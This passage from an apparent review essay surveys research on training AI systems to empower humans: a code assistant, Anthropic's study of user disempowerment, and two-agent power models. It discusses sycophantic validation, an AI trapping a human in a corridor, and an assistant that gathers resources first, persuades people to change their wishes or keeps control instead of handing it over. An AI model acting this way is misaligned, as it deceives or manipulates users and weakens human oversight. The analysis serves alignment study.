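In their model, the state is the program text so far. The assistant suggests a continuation, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and types some more. For training, the method takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how probable the actual continuation was. It keeps the longest stretch for which

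−log₂ P(stretch | text so far) < η

and trains the assistant to write that stretch and no more. The threshold η sets how much uncertainty the assistant may write through. At η = 0.32, the stretch as a whole must have a probability above 0.80. If the next five tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.3, the first four together have a probability of 0.85 and all five have 0.25, so the assistant learns to stop after the fourth. The fifth token is where programs start to differ, and the programmer writes it.

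The justification uses effective empowerment with γ = 0. The programmer's next token can't carry more information about the future text than the token's entropy. If the token is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence, so the assistant can type it instead.

This is sound but limited, because a token's entropy is a poor guide to its importance. In the simulations, the programmer couldn't change earlier code, so every token stayed in the text and its influence over the text exactly equaled its entropy. The assistant would stop for a variable's name, which is hard to predict but makes no difference to what the program does. A predictable token, however, can matter a great deal. If nearly everyone writes "less than" in a certain line but this programmer needs "less than or equal to", the assistant will fill in "less than".

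The tests with simulated programmers used 554 competition problems. Larger language models played the programmer, typing up to ten tokens at a time. The table gives the share of problems solved with Empower and with the best of the alternatives, which included the untrained assistant and versions trained to write a fixed number of tokens.

| Assistant model | Gemma as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
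|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six comparisons, although in one its lead was about the size of the standard error. The fixed-length versions did worse, which suggests that stopping at the right place matters more than being brief. Acceptance rates were misleading. With Llama as the programmer and the smaller Llama as the assistant, the programmer accepted 54% of suggestions limited to ten tokens and 32% of Empower's, but the ten-token suggestions led to about half as many correct programs. The comparison did not include a programmer working alone, so it doesn't show how much any of the assistants helped.

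Eighteen people then worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes without help before trying two assistants on the same problem. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. The baseline was the untrained model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant (not significant) | 61% | 39% |
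| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People preferred Empower (p = 0.015), but they rejected more than 90% of the suggestions from each assistant. Judging by the figures, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from its rival, so Empower helped mostly by interrupting less and leaving less to clean up. Ellis and colleagues report preferences and editing behaviour, but not whether participants solved the problem.

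The study used η = 4 because people in a pilot liked that version. A stretch then needs a probability of only 1 in 16, so it can include three 50-50 choices. The assistant people preferred could therefore make some decisions for them.

Ellis and colleagues write that an assistant trained to empower itself would seek power, and that theirs avoids this risk because it is built for collaboration. The way it learns is a more convincing reason, since Empower copies selected stretches of existing text and never searches for actions that raise a score. The cook's assistant does search for such actions, so this reason doesn't apply to it.

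### When people hand over the decision

Programming is a favourable setting for this idea, since a wrong suggestion takes only a few keystrokes to correct. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people use a chatbot for other parts of their lives. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper.

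In the study's terms, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The table combines the rates of "severe" ratings from Anthropic's summary with the study's counts of conversations in which the user appeared to have been affected.

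| | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments not the person's own | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions against the person's values | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes conversations with only moderate potential. It probably understates the problem, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software. Empower was tested on software, where this kind of harm is rarest.

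In most of these conversations, users voluntarily asked Claude what to do or write, and Claude told them. Some sent romantic messages that Claude had scripted, including the emojis and the time to send them, and a few later wrote that the messages hadn't been their own.

A measure of influence would detect part of this. If someone types "what should I say?" at every turn and sends whatever comes back, their own words carry little information about the messages they send. An assistant that stopped at the next real decision would leave it to them. But a break-up message can be important and still be predictable, so an assistant that completes whatever is predictable might well write it.

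Training an assistant to maximize the user's influence over the conversation would favour flattery, even when the user's beliefs are false. Sharma and colleagues found that the most common mechanism behind false beliefs was sycophantic validation, in which Claude confirmed what the user already suspected. Suppose a user is equally likely to suggest that their partner is manipulating them or that their partner is not. If the assistant agrees either way, the user has 1 bit of influence over its answer. If it judges the evidence and gives the same answer regardless of what the user suggests, the user has no influence over it.

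The two approaches also define power differently. The study's definition concerns what happens to a person rather than what they are able to do. Someone who lets an AI write a public comment that misstates their views is disempowered, even though they could have written their own. A prisoner who sees their situation clearly and acts on their own values counts as empowered within it, even though they have very few options. A measure of options would reverse both classifications. Each approach omits something most people would consider part of having power over their lives, so a high score on one can't substitute for a high score on the other.

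One finding does favour training signals that don't depend on users' approval. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs kept approving. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, on 360 invented prompts. Selecting answers by its scores didn't increase disempowering answers, but didn't reduce them by much either. Empower uses no ratings, so it can't learn to please people in this way. But it learns from what programmers usually write, so a user with unusual intentions still has to notice when the usual code is wrong.

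## A human and a faster-learning AI on one grid

*Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Edouard Harris and Simon Suo, 2022) and two companion posts study a human who shares a world with an AI that has its own goals. This differs from the assistants described so far, which all work for someone, and from the theorems on power-seeking, which model people only as part of the environment. Harris and Suo gave the human and the AI separate POWER values and computed both on small grids. When the two had unrelated goals, positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other.

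### POWER for two agents

With two agents, the best policy for each depends on what the other does. One could look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither agent gains by changing only its own. But a game can have several equilibria with different values, and then POWER has no single value. Harris and Suo avoid this by letting the agents learn one after the other:

1. Draw two reward functions, one for the human and one for the AI, from a joint distribution. This distribution sets how closely the goals are related.
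2. The human learns the best policy for their reward function while the AI moves at random. This represents a person who learned to live in a world without powerful AI.
3. The human's policy is now frozen. The AI learns the best policy for its own reward function against it.
4. Work out what each agent earns from every state, then repeat with many pairs of reward functions and take the average.

Each agent's POWER is then calculated with the single-agent formula, except that the human's optimal value is replaced by the value of the frozen policy alongside the trained AI. The AI therefore has the best policy for the world they share, while the human still has the policy that was best before the AI was trained. Harris and Suo justify this by assuming that a powerful AI will learn so much faster than people that, by comparison, people will seem to stand still.

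A state is a pair of positions, one for each agent. Each pair gives each agent a separate random reward between 0 and 1. The human's rewards therefore change when the AI moves, even if the two can't block each other.

If γ is close to 0, only the next step matters, and a hand calculation shows where the opposition comes from. Suppose each agent has either one or two possible moves. The human learned alongside an AI that moved at random, so the human picks the move with the best average reward over the AI's possible moves. The AI knows what the human will do and picks the move with the best reward for itself.

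| Human's moves | AI's moves | Human's POWER, unrelated goals | AI's POWER, unrelated goals | POWER of each, identical goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.617 | 0.667 | 0.783 |

If a human has two moves and the AI has only one, the human chooses between two known rewards. If the AI also has two moves, the human chooses between two averages, which differ less, so the human gains less by choosing. The AI's second move lowers the human's reward by 0.05 when their goals are unrelated, but raises it by 0.117 when their goals are identical, because the AI then picks what both of them want.

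### The 3×3 grid

Harris and Suo started with a grid of nine cells, which gives 81 pairs of positions. When both agents had the same reward function, their POWER was identical in every state, so the correlation was 1. The human had the most POWER when both agents were in the centre, where each can reach the most cells quickly. The AI's position mattered more than the human's own. The human's POWER was 0.921 with the human in a corner and the AI in the centre, but 0.914 with the positions swapped, so a human whose goals the AI shares does better by giving the central position to the more capable agent.

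When the two agents' goals were unrelated, the human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. The correlation between the two agents' POWER across the 81 states was about −0.5. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default": the agents want different things from the environment although their goals aren't in conflict.

They also tested intermediate cases by giving the agents identical reward functions with probability β and unrelated ones otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER stayed negative until β reached about 0.2, so on this grid a modest resemblance between the goals was enough to remove the opposition on average. The threshold depends on this way of mixing goals, and Harris and Suo warn that a correlation is a poor measure of alignment outside such examples. Two reward functions can agree over most states even if the state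 the AI values most, and will therefore seek, is one of the worst for the human.

### The maze

The larger experiment used a 31-cell maze, and the agents' goals were unrelated throughout. The agents could share a cell in one version but not in the other, where either could therefore block a corridor. The table gives the correlation between their POWER.

| Discount rate | Sharing a cell allowed | Sharing a cell forbidden |
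|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents to share a cell strengthened the opposition between them only when they were far-sighted. It weakened the opposition between short-sighted agents, because each loses POWER when the other blocks its way. In one example, the human stayed in the same cell while the AI was either in the corridor next to the human or at a junction further away. When the agents could share a cell, the human had more POWER with the AI in the corridor (0.680 against 0.653), because the AI had fewer moves there. When they couldn't, the AI in the corridor blocked one of the human's moves, and the human had more POWER with the AI at the junction (0.651 against 0.640). The AI's POWER was also lower when the two were adjacent, so both had a reason to keep apart.

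A far-sighted AI has more to gain from blocking the human. One corridor in the maze is a dead end, and an AI at its entrance can trap the human inside. The AI's POWER was highest, and the human's was very low, when the human was in that corridor and the AI was two steps away from being able to block the entrance. As Harris and Suo raised the discount rate, signs of this pattern appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

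The AI gains more from being able to trap the human than from doing it, because standing at the mouth of the corridor also restricts the AI. As Harris explained to a reader, the AI in this case prefers keeping its own options open to restricting the human's.

The horizon affects the overall correlation less than one might expect from the corridor. When the agents cannot share a cell, the correlation is −0.45 at both discount rates. When they can, the far-sighted agents are less opposed than the short-sighted ones. The correlation is taken over all 930 or 961 states, so it gives little weight to the few where one agent can trap the other, although those states matter most to a person in the corridor.

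### What the opposition depends on

Most of the opposition comes from goals that concern both agents' positions. If each agent cared only about its own position and the two could share cells, neither agent's position would affect the other's POWER, and the correlation over all pairs of positions would be 0. "Unrelated goals" here means that the agents' reward numbers are unrelated, but each agent still has preferences about where the other stands. This also helps explain why trapping the human is useful to an AI with random goals, since the AI's reward depends partly on the human's position.

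Something similar could happen between agents that care only about themselves if they need the same narrow passage. In the single-agent maze, a short-sighted agent had high POWER at every junction, while a far-sighted one had it mainly in a few central cells. Harris thought this hinted at competition for those cells. The two-agent maze supports that idea only when the agents can get in each other's way, and it might not hold in a world with plenty of room and few bottlenecks.

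The results also depend on the AI learning much faster than the human. The AI's POWER hardly depended on the human's position, apparently because the AI could exploit the human's fixed, predictable policy almost perfectly. A human who could learn again would lose less. In the one-step example with two moves each, a human who knew the AI's next move would choose between two known rewards and be back at 0.667, provided the AI didn't then change its move. Harris and Suo agree that their setting describes the limit in which AI has far outpaced people, not the period before that. They made the AI act randomly during the human's training, which also matters, because in early tests a fixed routine left the human easier to exploit.

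Finally, Harris and Suo drew the AI's goals at random from a uniform distribution, whereas a designer would try to get well past the threshold of 0.2. They describe their evidence as a handful of examples from hundreds of runs, not a systematic study. Gladstone AI, the company Harris co-founded, has released the code, so others can check how far the pattern extends.

### When one agent's gain is the other's loss

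An earlier theorem covers agents whose goals are completely opposed. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, 2021) defines a player's POWER as the best expected reward the player could get if everyone else kept their present strategy, averaged over the goals the player might have. In constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium.

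The proof is short. Each player could get at least as much as they do get, and the amounts they do get add up to c, so the amounts they could get add up to at least c. The two totals are equal only if no player could do better by changing strategy, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

For example, a human and an AI each choose the left or the right door. The human gets 1 if they choose the same door, and the AI gets 1 if they choose different doors, so c is 1.

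| Human goes left | AI goes left | Human's average reward | AI's average reward | Human's POWER | AI's POWER | Total POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 80% | never | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

When both choose at random, neither can do better. A human who favours the left door raises the AI's POWER to 0.8, because the AI can exploit that bias by always going right. But doing so makes the AI predictable too, and the human could then win every time by also going right. As players get better at exploiting such biases, the sum of their POWER falls toward 1, and at equilibrium one player can have more POWER only if another has less.

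Daniel Kokotajlo objected in a comment on the post that this definition gives the players more collective power the worse they all play. Turner replied that the result reflects something real, since when one player plays poorly, the others can do more. But the last row seems a strange description of a human who loses four times out of five. Harris and Suo's method would score that human at 0.2, because it measures what the human's frozen policy earns. Against an AI that learns faster, 0.2 is the more useful figure, because the human could win every time only if the AI failed to notice the change in policy.

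The theorem can't show that AI systems and people will come into conflict, because it covers only constant-sum games, in which the players' interests conflict by definition. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that POWER is also scarce in many other games but had not proved it. A follow-up paper, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, hypothesizes that scarcity depends on how well the agents' goals are aligned. The grid results fit this hypothesis but don't confirm it, because they use a different definition of POWER. Turner has also added a warning about reward functions to his own copy of the 2021 post, similar to his note on the 2019 post.

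### Penalizing power over others

If agents tend to gain at each other's expense, a designer can penalize the power one has over another. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, do this for teams of AI agents. They define one agent's power over another as how much it could reduce the other's total reward by acting against it for a single step. Each agent then maximizes its task reward minus λ times the power its teammates have over it.

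In their simplest game, an agent can play X, which earns 3 but lets an opponent cut this to 0, or Y, which earns 2 whatever the opponent does. With the penalty, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so the agent chooses Y when λ is above one third. Li and Dennis prove that there is always a set of policies in which every agent makes its best trade-off between reward and exposure. They apply the penalty in every state, including those reached only after something has gone wrong. If it applied only at the start, one agent's failure would lead the rest to trust their teammates more.

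Li and Dennis tested the penalty in a version of Overcooked with a shared pot in the middle and a private pot further away for each cook. In the fastest plan, one cook uses the shared pot, but the other can then ruin the soup with a wrong ingredient. With a penalty of λ = 0.25, the better of their two training methods reduced the cooks' power over each other by about 60% and the task reward by 10%, from 104.9 to 94.4. In another version, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion that subtracted 100,000 from the reward, and only this method kept the agents out of that danger while still earning most of the reward.

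Adapting the penalty to protect a person from an AI would take more work. A single hostile step does little harm in the maze, because the AI needs two steps to reach the corridor and then has to stay there. A one-step measure would therefore mostly miss the threat. An AI also has no power in this sense over someone whose outcome is equally bad whatever the AI does, so penalizing only its power over a person could reward it for making the harm permanent.

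### An AI whose goal is the human's POWER

A designer could instead make the human's power the AI's goal, as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes with a related measure. Such an AI doesn't belong to the case of unrelated goals, even though its reward is statistically independent of the human's goal. Its reward in each state is the human's POWER there, which is an average over everything the human might want, so it stays the same whatever this particular human wants. Comparing the two reward functions draw by draw, as Harris and Suo do to get β, therefore wouldn't reveal that the AI is trying to help the human.

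Harris and Suo drew the AI's rewards without favouring any state, while this AI gets more reward wherever the human has more POWER. The correlation between the human's POWER in each state and the reward the AI can expect from there on would therefore have to be strongly positive, whereas the experiments with unrelated goals found −0.3 to −0.5. It needn't be exactly 1, because the AI's expected reward also includes POWER that the human will gain later. A designer can give the AI only an estimate of human POWER, and that estimate most needs to be right in the states the AI values most, because the AI will try to reach them.

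The human's POWER also depends on what the AI does, and so on the AI's goal. When their goals were unrelated, the human had the most POWER with the AI in a corner, but when their goals were identical, the human had the most with the AI in the centre. An AI that acts to increase the human's POWER could be closer to the second case, which would give it a reason to seek the centre for itself. A designer therefore can't assume that human POWER measured beside an AI with random goals will be the same beside this one.

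## An assistant that gathers resources before it helps: the effect of the horizon

An AI that works to increase a person's power may do better if it first increases its own, because money, computers and access would let it do more for the person later. How long it spends on this depends on its horizon. Jacob Cannell (*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, 2022) argued that an AI with a long horizon only has to empower people and doesn't need to know what they value. Several readers replied that a long horizon could make things worse.

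Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compared two plans. In one, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday, to use for the rest of their life. In the other, it spends Monday making the person hungrier for power, so that they are better at acquiring resources from Tuesday on. Byrnes considers the first plan good and the second bad, but he didn't see how a formula for empowerment would treat them differently. If both plans leave the person with the same options from Tuesday on, a measure of those options would score the plans equally.

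### Cannell's case for a long horizon

Cannell estimates that a human brain runs through about 100 billion cycles between birth and reproduction, and no brain can plan that far ahead in detail. He thinks evolution therefore produced brains that seek knowledge, status, wealth and other things that help with almost any distant goal. An AI could take the same shortcut. It wouldn't have to learn exactly what people value, because giving them more power now will later help them get more of whatever they value.

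He also writes the claim as a limit. Let V be a state's true value to a person, and P the person's power in that state. As γ approaches 1, the plan that maximizes the discounted sum of P should approach the plan that maximizes the discounted sum of V, for a wide class of values. A reply under *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* (2023) makes the stronger claim that at a discount rate of 1, all agents have the same best plan, which is to take control of the universe.

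The limit is also Cannell's answer to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once someone optimizes it. If the long-term plans for most goals merge, optimizing for power can't lead far from any of them. One commenter replied by imagining a box that encrypts everything a person does and uses the output to determine the fate of the universe. Forcing the person to sit at the box would give their actions enormous influence, but they would be unlikely to get a universe they liked, even with a longer horizon.

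The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't support a claim as strong as Cannell's. In the six-state house, with independent uniform tastes and γ near 1, the kitchen, study, workshop, porch and garden are each the best place to end up for a fifth of tastes, and a far-sighted person goes to their favourite and stays. A plan that maximizes the person's POWER takes them to the porch and keeps them there, since the porch is the only one of the five with a way out. That plan is right for one taste in five, and raising γ further doesn't make it right for the others. In some environments, the best plans for most goals start the same way but end differently.

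Cannell acknowledges that, in his design, an AI that serves people would start by gathering power for itself, just as a selfish one would. The two differ only in whose power they try to increase, and their behavior would diverge later, at a time that depends on their discount rates. People therefore couldn't tell them apart early on by watching what they did or said, so he suggests testing AI systems in simulated worlds and inspecting their internal workings.

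### Saving and spending

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that an AI that only wants him to be powerful doesn't care what he uses the power for. It even has a reason to stop him from using it, because using power often means spending it. Byrnes developed this objection in his post *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). People want friendship, beauty and fun for their own sake, and want power mainly as a way to get such things. An AI that wants people to end up with as much power as possible would not want them to "cash in" that power.

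In replies included in Byrnes's post, Cannell points out that power at one time serves goals at a later time, so the AI should maximize the power people have before they spend it, not what they have left afterwards. But he adds that long-term utility never provides a reason to spend power, so an AI would need a separate, learned model of what people want in the short term, such as an expensive meal. This is why his title includes the word "almost".

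The claim that long-term utility never calls for spending leads to a paradox. If savings grow by 5% per period and a person will spend them all at once, each period of waiting multiplies their discounted value by 1.05γ, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 that is 0.945, so the person should spend immediately. At γ = 0.99 it is about 1.04, so waiting one more period always looks better, and someone who keeps waiting never gets any benefit from the savings. Byrnes makes a similar point about the AI. If its goal is always for people to have power later, using that power now never serves the goal, and the time to use it never arrives.

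Cannell proposed that the AI maximize people's power at a fixed date, such as 2048 if that is when it becomes possible to run human minds as software. The AI would then have no reason to care how people spend their power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would remove the problem he had raised. But until 2048 the AI would still have a reason to discourage spending, and it would value resources that stop working in 2049 as much as resources that last. Cannell would replace the single date with a continuous schedule and a discount rate learned from people. That restores the value of lasting resources, but it also restores the AI's reason to object when people spend them.

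Stephen Zhao raised the same difficulty about choosing a cutoff. An AI with too short a cutoff is short-sighted, while one with too long a cutoff makes people hoard money. He gave examples of people who deliberately give up options, such as tourists who go deep into the ocean in a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. He also pointed to the spacecraft copilot that hovered instead of landing when Du and colleagues gave the empowerment bonus too much weight. Cannell replied that the spacecraft game is too short to test his claim. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of work to do after landing, hovering would be a poor way to keep options open.

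He is right, provided the model includes those years. If the model ends with a craft that can't move, a longer horizon only adds steps without options, and hovering for as long as possible is still the best plan. The modeler has to extend the description of states along with the horizon.

The commenter JenniferRM asked what the AI would do if she decided to end her life after living fully for 500 years. Cannell answered that an AI concerned solely with her empowerment would not want her to give up, and he later argued that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide. Another reader replied that euthanasia is legal in several countries. JenniferRM's objection extends beyond suicide, because such an AI would disfavour any choice that left her with less than the most power available. If she had to overpower it or bargain with it to get her way, she would count the design as a failure.

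### Changing what the person wants

An AI that can't stop someone from giving up their power might still persuade them to want to keep it. In the house example, this raises the assistant's reward, which at each step is the person's POWER, calculated with uniform tastes. The person is standing on the porch and wants to live in the garden, which they can't leave once they enter.

| What the assistant does | Where the person stays | Person's POWER from then on | One-step empowerment |
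|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Garden | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Bricks up the gate | Porch | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Leaves the gate open and persuades the person to prefer the porch | Porch | 2/3 | 1 bit |

Bricking up the gate gains nothing, because the person loses the option that made the porch valuable. Persuasion works because both measures leave out what this particular person wants, so changing their wishes doesn't lower the assistant's score. The assistant can also use a cruder method, blocking the gate at the last moment every time the person reaches for the handle. This works if the calculation leaves out what the assistant itself will do next, because the gate then counts as open until that moment.

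Cannell replied to the example of Monday and Tuesday that an AI more capable than people would produce wealth for them more effectively by itself than by brainwashing them. That may well be true of wealth, but on the porch the assistant has nothing to earn, and only a change in the person's wishes raises the score. His post also describes persuading people to seek more power as "fairly low hanging fruit". He expects that human minds could eventually become the main limit on human power, and that an AI would then alter some aspects of them, which he thinks would probably be in people's long-term interest.

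Steiner compared changing values to water running downhill. Some streams end in a nearby pond, where you can still tell where the water came from, but too many rivers lead to the ocean. He objected that an AI that maximized his power would bring him to the same place whether he started as a human, a sadist or a machine that wants paperclips. Cannell replied that the AI would have no reason to change anyone's long-term goals, though it might have a reason to change their discount rate to match its own. He added that it would have to preserve a person's identity, since otherwise it would be empowering somebody else.

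Steiner thought this requirement would protect him less than it seems to. An AI searching for the most powerful future version of him would make sure that version passed the test for identity, and would change everything the test doesn't cover. Byrnes imagined a system of automatic contracts that coordinated people better than trust and friendship do. An AI might install such a system and remove the feelings it had made unnecessary. Cannell replied that a conservative model of what counts as humanity would prevent changes on this scale. If so, the protection comes entirely from that model and not from the measure of power. Somebody would have to specify which changes to a person are acceptable, which is close to specifying what people value.

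Effective empowerment would not reward the persuasion on the porch, since a person who never uses the gate has no influence through it. But it can reward a change that makes a person's choices less predictable, because such choices carry more information into the future, whether or not the person gets more of what they want.

### What the theorems imply about this AI

Franzmeyer and colleagues used the theorems on power-seeking to justify helping someone whose goal is unknown. The same theorems don't show that the AI will seek power too, because the designers chose the AI's goal and therefore know what it is.

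"Increase this person's power" is a single reward function, and most of the others in its orbit don't track the person's power. Knowing which policies are optimal for most of the orbit therefore doesn't determine which policy is best for the function the designers picked. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

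The theorems therefore don't prove that a human-power objective makes an AI seek power. The objective favours seeking power only in situations where the AI could use that power to give the person more options. A larger budget wouldn't help a robot that only has to open one unlocked door, but a laboratory might greatly help one that looks after someone with an untreated disease. The same objective favours letting the person switch the AI off if they would have more options with it off.

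The objective also counts what the person loses while the AI gathers resources. Unlike the AI with unrelated goals in Harris and Suo's maze, an AI with a human-power objective would lose reward for every step the person spent trapped in the corridor. It would accept that loss to gather resources only if the later gain were large enough, and the discount rate determines how large.

### Building capacity first

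The following example is invented for illustration and comes from none of the works above. An assistant can help at once, which gives the person 2 bits of empowerment in every period. It can also spend three periods building up its capacity, during which the person has only 1 bit, and then provide 4 bits in every later period. The assistant maximizes the discounted sum of the person's bits:

Help now: 2/(1 − γ)

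Build first: 1 + γ + γ² + 4γ³/(1 − γ) = (1 + 3γ³)/(1 − γ)

Building is better when γ³ exceeds 1/3, which happens when γ is above about 0.69. The last column of the table gives the longest building time, in whole periods, that would still be worthwhile.

| γ | Help now | Build for three periods | Longest worthwhile building time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.75 | 1 period |
| 0.9 | 20 | 31.9 | 10 periods |
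| 0.99 | 200 | 391 | 109 periods |

At γ = 0.99, the person gives up about 3 discounted bits during the three periods and gains about 194 afterwards. The assistant would accept a wait of up to 109 periods for the same reward. If a period is a year, that wait is longer than most people live, so in a model that leaves out the person's death, the assistant would build for someone who will never benefit.

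Once the capacity exists, the assistant has a second decision to make. It can keep control and do as the person asks, which gives the person 4 bits per period, but in each period there is a chance p that the arrangement fails for good and leaves the person with nothing. Or it can hand the capacity over. The person uses it less skilfully and has 3 bits per period, but keeps them permanently.

Keep: 4/(1 − γ(1 − p))

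Hand over: 3/(1 − γ)

Keeping control is better than handing over when p, the chance of failure, is below (1 − γ)/(3γ). This limit is 3.7% at γ = 0.9 and 0.34% at γ = 0.99. With a 1% chance of failure, the assistant with γ = 0.9 would keep control (36.7, against 30 for handing over), and the one with γ = 0.99 would hand over (300, against 201 for keeping control). A long horizon favours gathering capacity, and it also favours handing that capacity over if the calculation includes the risk of failure. An assistant that expects to hand over has slightly less reason to build capacity, so it builds only if γ exceeds 0.79.

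This agrees with Cannell's hope. He considers it quite plausible that such an AI would eventually give all its computing resources to people and no longer have a reason to exist. But the result depends on who estimates the risks. With p set to zero, the assistant keeps control at every discount rate. The most serious risk is a flaw in the assistant's own objective, and an assistant that takes its objective to be correct will not include that risk in p. Cannell writes that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, is useful only if the AI doesn't start with the right objective. But designers would want corrigibility because they can't be sure they have found the right objective.

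The result also depends on the person never losing the capacity. If the person would lose it with probability q per period, keeping control is better whenever p is below (1 − γ)/(3γ) + 4q/3. At γ = 0.99 and q = 1%, the limit rises from 0.34% to 1.7%. A far-sighted assistant that considers people careless would therefore keep control even if it considered itself somewhat more likely to fail than they are.

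### Inconvenience and irreversible loss

A longer horizon also changes which losses of POWER matter, because it lowers the limit on losses that the agent can reverse in one step. If an agent can move between two states in either direction, in one step and with certainty, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ (Turner and colleagues, Proposition 5.5). This limit is 0.5 at γ = 0.5, 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

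To see why, call the states s and s′. An agent in s can always go to s′ first and then follow the best policy from there. In POWER, the next step has a weight of 1 − γ and everything after it has a weight of γ, so

POWER(s) ≥ (1 − γ) · E[R(s′)] + γ · POWER(s′)

POWER(s) can therefore be lower than POWER(s′) by at most (1 − γ) · (POWER(s′) − E[R(s′)]). The second factor can't exceed 1, because both of its terms lie between 0 and 1. The same argument works with s and s′ exchanged.

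If getting back takes ten such steps, the limit is ten times as large, which is still small when γ is close enough to 1. This limit doesn't apply to irreversible changes. A person who leaves the hall for the kitchen and can't return drops in POWER from about 5/6 to 1/2, and no increase in γ shrinks that loss. An assistant with a long horizon would give little weight to inconvenience and guard mainly against losses that nobody can undo. This is sensible when the danger is a fatal accident, but less welcome if the assistant moves everything the person uses ten steps further away, since even a permanent detour reduces POWER only slightly when the person can stay where they arrive.

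The proposition covers only changes that the person can reverse. If the assistant locks a door and keeps the key, the person can't undo the change themselves, and the bound doesn't apply. How much they have lost then depends on whether the assistant will unlock the door. Someone waiting for an assistant to finish building its capacity is in the same position.

Empowerment over a fixed number of steps treats distance differently. Turner and colleagues object that it requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and takes no account of the discount rate. An assistant that bricks up the gate between the porch and the garden, while the person is still in the hall, changes the measures as follows:

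| Measure, from the hall | Gate open | Gate bricked up |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over one step | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Empowerment over two steps | 2.32 bits | 2 bits |
| POWER at γ = 0.5 | 0.808 | 0.800 |
| POWER at γ = 0.9 | 0.826 | 0.800 |
| POWER at γ near 1 | 0.833 | 0.800 |

The one-step measure doesn't capture the loss. An assistant that looked ten steps ahead would still overlook a door that takes eleven steps to reach. POWER gives a door less weight the further away it is, but the weight stays above 0 for any γ above 0.

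### The person's horizon and the assistant's

An objective that sums a person's POWER over time contains two discount rates:

Σ γ_Aᵗ · POWER(sₜ, γ_H)

The person's rate, γ_H, sets how far ahead the person's goals extend, and so how much a distant option is worth to them. The assistant's rate, γ_A, sets how much of the person's power the assistant will give up now for more later. Combining a short horizon for the person's options with a long horizon for the assistant's task can lead to bad results, as it did with the helper that blocked the passage to the apple.

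The assistant and the person it helps can also disagree about how much to discount the future. Someone who is old or ill, or who needs help this week, might use a discount factor of 0.6 per period. For that person, immediate help in the building example is worth 5 bits and building first is worth 4.1. An assistant with a discount factor of 0.9 values them at 20 and 31.9 bits, so it builds first.

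Cannell suggests adjusting the AI's discount rate toward the person's, but warns that adjusting it too far would undo the convergence his argument relies on, because power is a good stand-in for a person's goals only over the long term. For the short term, he would have the AI learn directly what people want, which he expects to be much easier than learning their long-term values. Byrnes suspects that if designers chose this addition well enough, the empowerment part would become unnecessary or even harmful.

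The assistant could also settle the disagreement by making the person more patient. If it raised the person's discount rate from 0.6 to 0.7, building first would score slightly higher by the person's own reckoning too (6.8 bits against 6.7), and the person would agree to a plan they would have refused before.

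## An objective built from human power, tested on a pause button and a destroy button

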